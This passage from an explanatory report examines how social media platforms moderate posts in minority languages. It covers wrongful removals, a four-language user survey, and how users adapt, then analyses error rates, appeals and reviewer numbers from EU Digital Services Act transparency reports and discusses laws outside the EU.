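Wrongful removals are harder to trace than missed threats because the post is gone and the people who would have seen it don't know what they missed. The best-known dispute is about Meta's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. The 2022 report mentioned earlier, by the same consultancy that had studied Myanmar, assessed that treatment and linked wrongful moderation to mismatched dialects.

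That finding identifies a cause inside Meta's system. When Meta removes a Palestinian user's post, the user can document the removal but usually can't tell whether a classifier or a Moroccan reviewer misread the post.

A large number of wrongful removals in Arabic wouldn't be enough to show that Meta treated Hebrew speakers better. The leaked estimate of wrongful terrorism flags has this limitation because it covers only Arabic. A fair comparison needs the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, and it has to separate the effects of bad language tools from those of the rules themselves. For example, a rule against praising banned organisations will affect Arabic speakers more if most of the listed organisations operate in Arabic, even if every reviewer understands every post.

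Since January 2025, Meta has required higher confidence for most removals. This should have reduced wrongful removals in Arabic, but the company hasn't published error rates by language that would show whether it did. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, writes that researchers in the region still report excessive moderation five years after the leak and that ways to get a decision corrected "have all but collapsed". EFF gives no new error rate, so this is evidence that complaints continue but doesn't show how common the errors are.

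Users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia told Elswah and colleagues in 2024 that platforms often restricted their posts about the war in Gaza. Most of these interviews took place before Meta's change, and they don't establish why platforms restricted the posts. A platform could have restricted a Tunisian's post about Gaza because a poor classifier flagged it, because a reviewer didn't know the dialect, or because a fluent reviewer applied a rule correctly.

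### What people lose when posts disappear

Removing a post can destroy evidence. One user told Elswah and colleagues that a platform removed screenshots the user had published to expose harassment, but left up the harassing posts despite repeated reports. If a classifier was responsible, it may have made the same mistake as the classifiers that flagged counter-speech in the HateCheck tests.

In a war, the lost evidence may concern serious crimes. BSR listed the removal of posts meant to expose human rights violations among the risks in Myanmar, and suggested a system to preserve removed content. Facebook kept data from military accounts and pages that it removed in 2018, and in 2020 it began giving some of that data to UN investigators. A platform can therefore take a post out of public view without destroying it. But Facebook had chosen those accounts deliberately. If a classifier removes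 a villager's video by mistake, the video may not be preserved, because nobody at the company knows that it is evidence.

Political speech and income can suffer too. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who makes TikTok videos in Swahili, mostly about politics, found his account gone in February 2025. TikTok restored it after he appealed but never told him why it had removed it, according to Chamisa. Although the removal and reversal are documented, it is only a guess that TikTok misunderstood his Swahili. Losing an account for even a few days could be expensive for a creator who earns money from videos, but Chamisa gives no figure for Busolo's losses.

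TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second. These totals include spam, nudity and other content that clearly broke the rules, so they can't be used to count the creators who lost work unfairly. They also aren't broken down by language.

Leaving threats up can also deprive the public of news. Lucy Kassa, an Ethiopian journalist who reported on abuses by government forces in Tigray, told Amnesty International that she fled to Nairobi after Facebook posts incited violence against her. She had to flee again when a government account with hundreds of thousands of followers published her photograph and called for her arrest. Kassa herself describes the link between the posts and the harm, so it is much clearer than in the killings. It is less clear whether language was the reason the posts stayed up, because the government's involvement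 may have mattered more.

### What 562 users reported

In the survey by Elswah and colleagues, 41 percent of the 562 frequent social media users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The table shows the results by language, with group sizes calculated from the published percentages.

| Language group | Respondents | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Main reason they suspected |
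|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 57.8% | 77.5% | To silence their opinion |
| Quechua | 161 | 42.2% | 69% | Political reasons |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41.4% | 62% | Political reasons |
| Swahili | 143 | 22.4% | 49.6% | They had broken the rules |

About two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who answered the question on reasons thought the platform wanted to silence them. That suspicion may come partly from experience with governments. Elswah and colleagues point to the marginalisation of Tamil in Sri Lanka and growing legal powers to demand removals. If an official ordered a post removed, the user would be right to call it censorship even if the platform's Tamil classifier worked perfectly.

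The difference between Tamil and Swahili speakers is too large to be due to chance in small samples, but it may reflect how respondents were recruited rather than how platforms moderate. A different local organisation recruited respondents in each region, and some of these organisations work on digital rights, so their contacts may post about politics more than most people do. The survey also had no comparison group of English speakers, so it can't show that platforms remove more posts in these languages than in English. Nor can it show that any particular removal was a mistake.

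The answers about reasons need particular care because they come from 251 people, about 20 more than had reported a removal. Most of the excess is in the Maghrebi Arabic group, where the published percentages imply that 65 people gave reasons but only 46 had reported a removal. Some may have been describing posts they suspected a platform had hidden without telling them.

The survey can show how people interpret moderation when platforms don't explain it, and those beliefs affect what they post. Removals alone don't explain who distrusts platforms. Quechua speakers reported the second-highest rate of removals, yet more than 54 percent said they trusted platforms with their content, the highest share of the four groups. About 61 percent of Maghrebi Arabic speakers said they did not trust platforms with their content, although they reported almost the same rate of removals.

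About 67 percent of respondents had also reported someone else's post. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say that platforms ignored their reports, and Swahili speakers described better results. Tamil speakers from oppressed castes and LGBTQ+ people said in interviews that they often got no response even when they reported well-known slurs.

### How people adapt

Some people stop talking about certain subjects. In Myanmar, BSR found growing self-censorship among activists, women and minorities because of harassment on Facebook. Maghrebi Arabic speakers avoided particular words because they expected the platform to remove their posts. A platform that both leaves up harassment and wrongly removes acceptable posts in the same language can therefore silence people in both ways, and its removal figures don't include what people chose not to post.

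Others disguise their writing to evade filters. This can keep a post up but may make it harder to follow or search for. Elswah and colleagues add that these altered spellings are often missing from training data, so classifiers misjudge them. Speakers who adapt to a bad classifier can therefore make their language even harder for the next one to learn.

People also change language. Some Quechua speakers switch from Spanish to Quechua to avoid moderation, while a creator who can't find an audience in Luo has a good reason to try English. Viewers may change too, and Kyrgyz parents fear that their children are switching to Russian through the videos they watch. The platform's influence is hard to separate from that of school, work and family, which can all push people towards the bigger language.

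When platforms ignore individual reports, users sometimes organise many people to report the same post, or ask a local organisation with contacts at the company to help. Both can get a dangerous post removed, but mass reporting works just as well against a journalist, and the organisations complain that companies answer slowly or not at all. Elswah and colleagues found a strong network of these organisations in the Maghreb, but many countries have nothing similar.

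Facebook users falsely linked Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher who documented abuses in Ethiopia, to Tigrayan forces and called for people to hunt him down. When he reported posts, Facebook either didn't answer or replied after a long time that the posts broke no rule. He now avoids the Ethiopian community in Kenya, where he lives, and doesn't think he could safely go home.

There is less evidence about people who leave social media altogether. A survey of frequent users excludes them, so if moderation drives away the people it treats worst, surveys like this one will underestimate the harm.

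### Could wider coverage make things worse?

A platform that can automatically analyze posts in a minority language can protect the language's speakers from threats. It can also remove more of their harmless posts and make it easier for a hostile government to find what they say. This is a serious objection to simply demanding more automated moderation in every language.

Suppose a platform introduced the classifier from the earlier example on prevalence in a language that had no classifier, and hate was as rare there as in the Kenyan tweets. If the platform removed every post the classifier flagged, speakers would lose almost 28 harmless posts for each hateful one removed.

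The fear of surveillance also has a basis in real events. In 2018 Myanmar's government was planning a "Social Media Monitoring Team", and its laws were vague enough that it could prosecute people for many ordinary posts. Activists told BSR that people linked to the authorities were using increasingly sophisticated surveillance and harassment on Facebook. One person feared that Facebook would cooperate with the monitoring team, but the company firmly denied that it would. Some also worried that if Facebook opened a local office to improve moderation, the government could threaten the office's staff to get data or force them to remove content.

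One reply is that leaving a language unmoderated doesn't hide its speakers from their own government. Myanmar's authorities had plenty of officials who could read Burmese, so Facebook's lack of Burmese speakers protected people making threats far more than it protected activists. This reply is weaker for smaller languages such as Ta'ang or Mon, which few officials may be able to read and where automated tools could save a government a great deal of work.

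Most of the people BSR consulted in Myanmar, who lived near the violence, worried more about their security than about excessive removals. "I'm dealing with scenarios where lives are at risk," one said. They were speaking a year after the massacres, and people elsewhere may weigh the risks differently. In the four-language survey, more than three-quarters of Tamil speakers worried about losing their posts, and slightly more of them worried about hate speech, so many people want protection from both.

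A platform with enough reviewers who speak the language can reduce the risk of wrongful removal by using a new classifier only to choose which posts they read first. It can also limit the spread of the most dangerous posts until someone has checked them, as Facebook began doing in Myanmar in 2018 with graphic violence and dehumanising comments. EFF likewise recommends that automated tools help human moderators rather than replace them.

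Human review does much less to protect speakers from surveillance. A company that can automatically find posts in Mon about the army could face a government demand for the names of the people who wrote them. The company can limit what it has to hand over by deleting the automated scores for posts that reviewers clear and by keeping staff and data out of the government's reach, but the government could still search the posts themselves.

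## Checking platforms through disclosures, appeals and law

Outsiders can rarely test a platform's own classifiers, so they depend on the figures it publishes, the decisions it reverses on appeal, and the records that a regulator or court can force it to hand over. The European Union requires the largest platforms to publish error rates by language, but only for 24 languages, and companies have complied unevenly.

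### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. They must also describe their reviewers' language skills and give accuracy figures "broken down by each official language of the Member States".

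In its reporting template, the Commission interprets this as the EU's 24 official languages. These include Irish and Maltese but not Catalan, which has millions of speakers, or Basque, Romani, Arabic or Ukrainian. Luxembourgish and Turkish seem to fit the wording of the law, as official languages of Luxembourg and Cyprus, but the template omits them because they aren't official languages of the EU itself. Meta has said it has additional reviewers for EU posts in other languages, without saying how many.

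The EU also runs a public database in which platforms record each decision to remove or restrict a post. They don't have to record the post's language. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the database, lists this omission among the law's blind spots. The eight largest social media platforms added 630 million records in the second half of 2025, and researchers have no reliable way to find the ones about posts in Slovak.

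Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for access to internal data, which might include a random sample of Slovak posts with their classifier scores. But this access is meant for research on risks in the EU, so it does little for people who speak Quechua or Amharic elsewhere.

### Reading Snap's report

The first reports in the EU's standard format cover July to December 2025. Before that, companies chose their own measures. For example, X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an earlier period measured errors by the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country.

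Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its first standardised report in February 2026 as eleven data files, listed on its Danish site as *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026). A second version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), replaced it on 1 April. Two analyses summarise what Snap reported: *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, and *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026) ("Opaque reports point to gaps in tech giants' content moderation"), by the Danish research centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

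| Subject of the file | What Snap reported |
|---|---|
| Action under Snap's own rules | 19.8 million measures, 91% of moderation decisions in "other" categories |
| Action after reports of illegal content | 2,961 measures following ordinary notices |
| Automated systems | Accuracy 84%, precision 94%, recall 95%, with a breakdown by country |
| Reviewers | Numbers by language, including 56 who speak Danish |

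The report gives no error rate for any language. Snap explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts, and that for some types of content it can't, so it used countries instead. Country is a poor substitute for language because Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Ireland would mostly describe posts in English rather than Irish.

Readers can also learn very little about hate speech from the figures for automated systems. Automated tools that search for violations accounted for about 0.87 percent of Snapchat's action against hate speech in the EU, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Snapchat's hate speech moderation report* (2026). A system could therefore have high overall precision and recall because it recognises spam or nudity, and still miss nearly all the hate speech in Latvian.

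Snap's three percentages are also inconsistent. With 95 percent recall and 94 percent precision, a system that checks 100 rule-breaking posts catches 95 of them and wrongly flags about 6 harmless ones. If the test contained no other posts, the system would be right about 95 of 106, or about 90 percent, and every harmless post it correctly left alone would raise that figure. Snap's accuracy figure of 84 percent is therefore too low for all three numbers to describe the same posts, at least on the usual definitions. Snap may have averaged each number separately across countries or types of violation.

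### Why the eight reports are hard to compare

Trujillo and colleagues evaluated the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in May 2026. Every platform's reports had problems with formatting, completeness or consistency. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages.

| Platform | How it broke down its accuracy figures |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | 24 languages |
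| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country |
| Pinterest | No breakdown |

The LinkedIn entry is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere describes the company's figures as a breakdown by country.

Most platforms reported nearly perfect results overall. But they seem to have tested their systems on very different collections of posts. If *a* is accuracy, *p* is precision and *r* is recall, the share of rule-breaking posts in the test must be

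(1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |

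A violation rate of 96 percent is implausible for TikTok videos as a whole. TikTok and X probably tested their systems mostly on posts that a person or a system had already flagged, while Facebook and YouTube seem to have included ordinary posts. X's reported recall is almost twice Facebook's, but a system can find 98.7 percent of the violations among flagged posts and still miss most of those elsewhere. Facebook may have reported its performance more honestly. The calculation assumes that the companies used the standard definitions, which other inconsistencies in their reports give some reason to doubt.

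The reports also don't match the EU's database, although both should describe the same decisions. YouTube reported about 30 million measures against users' content under its own rules, but the database contains about 170,000. X reported 20.9 million such measures and entered none in the database. TikTok's file on reviewers used country codes for some languages, so Irish appeared as "ie", for Ireland, instead of "ga".

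Vague categories make the disclosures even less informative. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculated that the eight platforms put about 240 million decisions into "other" categories. It also found that none of them had moderators for all 24 official EU languages, and that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none who spoke Danish. Yet Snap's hate-speech report for the same period describes human review in all 24. Snap might count reviewers who use translation software, or the two reports may use different definitions of language support.

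The European Commission wrote in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Kieran Maynard's public dashboard combines reports from 33 services, but it treats empty cells as zero or not applicable, so users need to check the original file before concluding that a platform had no errors or no reviewers in a language. Platforms published a second round of standardised reports in August 2026, which will show whether they have fixed any of these problems.

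### Facebook's error rates in large and small languages

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, just before the standard format took effect. It gives one error rate for each official EU language. Meta calls this the automation overturn rate, the percentage of automatically removed posts that Facebook later restored.

| Language | Automated removals later reversed |
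|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| English | 10.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

Maltese has the highest rate of all 24 languages, but Irish, also a small language, has one of the lowest. German and Italian did much worse than English despite having many speakers. The number of reviewers doesn't explain the pattern, since Meta listed 635 for German, one for Maltese and none for Irish.

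A low rate of restored posts may mean that Facebook made few mistakes or that it corrected few of them. Suppose its systems remove 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 2,000 of the removals in each language are mistakes. If users get 1,800 posts restored in one language and 600 in the other, the published rates are 18 and 6 percent, even though the systems made the same number of mistakes in both. Irish speakers might appeal less often, or the people who handle their appeals might not understand the posts. Meta cautions that some errors never lead to a restored post and that some restored posts weren't errors.

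The error rate doesn't count harmful posts that Facebook missed. A system that correctly removed one Maltese threat and missed a thousand others would have an error rate of zero. Meta also didn't give the number of removals for each language, so the Maltese rate could be based on a few hundred posts or many thousands, and nobody can calculate a confidence interval for it.

Meta's overall overturn rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1 percent, lower than the rate for any language on Facebook. The overall figure probably includes the more than 100 million Facebook accounts that automated systems closed, few of which Facebook restored.

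The new format improves on this by including recall, which accounts for missed posts. But readers can't trust the recall figures unless the reports explain how each company drew its sample of posts.

### What appeals reveal

Users in the EU filed 165 million appeals with platforms in the DSA's first two years, and 30 percent succeeded, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). These appeals corrected many mistakes, but their success rate isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win.

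The success of an appeal also depends on the type of rule. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored about 55 posts for every 100 appeals against removals for nudity, but about 12 for every 100 against removals for hateful conduct. Its hate-speech decisions may have been more accurate, or the second reviewer may have repeated the first reviewer's misunderstanding, which is more likely with an insult in dialect than with a photograph. Meta didn't publish these figures by language.

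People who lose an appeal can take the dispute to an independent body. The largest source of evidence here is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and had the power to consider about half of them. It made 10,285 decisions and reviewed the content in 2,907 of those cases.

| Cases in which the Centre reviewed the content | Number | Platform's decision overturned |
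|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |
| Posts removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Posts reported as hate speech but left up | 1,433 | 70% |

In the other 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those rulings as mistakes would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent, even though the Centre hadn't seen the content.

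The 59 percent figure depends on who complains. Three organisations that campaign against hate supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total. They looked for posts that seemed to break the rules, reported them, and sent the Centre those that platforms left up. This method is good for finding failures, but it leaves out the posts that platforms handled correctly.

Cases from two of these organisations come closest to giving results by language. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 percent of reviewed cases from digiQ, a Slovak group whose disputes were mostly about posts in Slovak, and in 64 percent of those from the Polish association Never Again. Platforms may moderate Slovak worse than Polish, but digiQ may also have chosen clearer cases, and Never Again's disputes often concerned politicians and other public figures, whose posts can be harder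 to judge.

The Centre publishes no breakdown by language. It accepts disputes about posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but users must complete the form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. A Slovak speaker who knows none of these needs help to file a complaint. Adding the language of each post to the published results would take little work and would at least show which speakers never use the system.

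Winning doesn't guarantee that anything changes, because the decisions aren't binding. The Centre knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its decisions for the three organisations. Meta reported implementing 32 percent of the decisions it received about Facebook from all such bodies in the first half of 2025.

### Rules outside the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require transparency reports from certain large services and choose what they must contain. Ofcom could therefore ask for error rates in Welsh, Urdu or Polish, but the Act doesn't require them. This power is more flexible than the EU's fixed list of languages, since Ofcom could include an immigrant language. Under Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content, large services should also consider their British users' languages when they staff moderation teams.

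India's 2021 online platform rules require large services to report monthly on complaints and removals. The companies must also review their automated tools for accuracy and bias, but they don't have to publish the results for Hindi, Tamil or any other language. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists its Indian report as available only in English.

Under Türkiye's rules, Meta has 48 hours to respond when someone asks it to remove content that violates their privacy or personality rights, and it reports on those requests twice a year in English and Turkish. These reports can show how often people request removals and how often Meta complies, but not how well Meta's systems interpret Turkish, or Kurdish, which millions of people in the country speak.

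Courts can obtain records that none of these reports contain. Abrham Meareg and others sued Meta in Kenya over Facebook's role in the Ethiopian war. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed. The ruling decided only where the claimants could sue, not whether Meta was responsible for any killing. If the case reaches a full trial, Facebook's internal records could show whether and when anyone who read Amharic opened the reports Abrham sent to Facebook. But court cases are slow, and they examine a few posts instead of measuring how a platform treats a language.

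### Should the law require language coverage?

The DSA required Meta to disclose that it had no Irish-language reviewers, but not to hire any. A stricter law could require any large platform that offers menus or sells advertising in a language to employ people who read that language, and to publish how often its systems wrongly remove posts and miss harmful ones.

The main argument for such a law is that companies otherwise invest where they earn the most. Disclosure alone has had mixed results. Snapchat and TikTok both published how many Danish-speaking moderators they had between 2023 and late 2025. In that time, Snapchat increased the number from 15 to 56, while TikTok cut it from 27 to 11.

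Measuring errors in one language would cost about $7,700 if three people labelled each of the roughly 28,600 posts needed to find 200 hateful ones, at the Kyrgyz study's rate of 9 cents per label. Even at ten times that rate, a large platform could easily afford it in dozens of languages. Human review is more expensive because covering a language around the clock takes at least five full-time reviewers, however few posts there are, which could be too much for a small company. Exempting small platforms would help, but a threshold based on total users, like the EU's, could also exempt a service that dominates one small language community.

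The law could also lead to more wrongful removals. If a regulator fined platforms only for harmful posts they missed, the cheapest response would be to lower the threshold for removal in every language their software handles poorly. Some people already use the DSA and EU privacy law to try to suppress posts they call defamatory, according to the *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Such demands are harder to resist when nobody on the staff can read the post. Requiring reviewers who know the language could therefore protect speech, provided the regulator treats wrongful removals as seriously as missed threats.

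State pressure is the hardest objection to answer. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company restricted more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, and automated blocking in Indonesia accounted for much of the change from the previous half-year. Better software for minority languages would help a government that can demand automated blocking on that scale. The US government has attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship (Tech Policy Press, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*). That criticism is much weaker against the reporting duties, because they require companies to publish how often they are wrong without telling them which posts to remove.

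A law requiring companies to open local offices would expose staff to the kind of government threats that some people in Myanmar feared. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring language skills without saying where reviewers must live. A platform could then hire Amharic speakers outside Ethiopia, though they would need to keep up with new slang and local politics from a distance.
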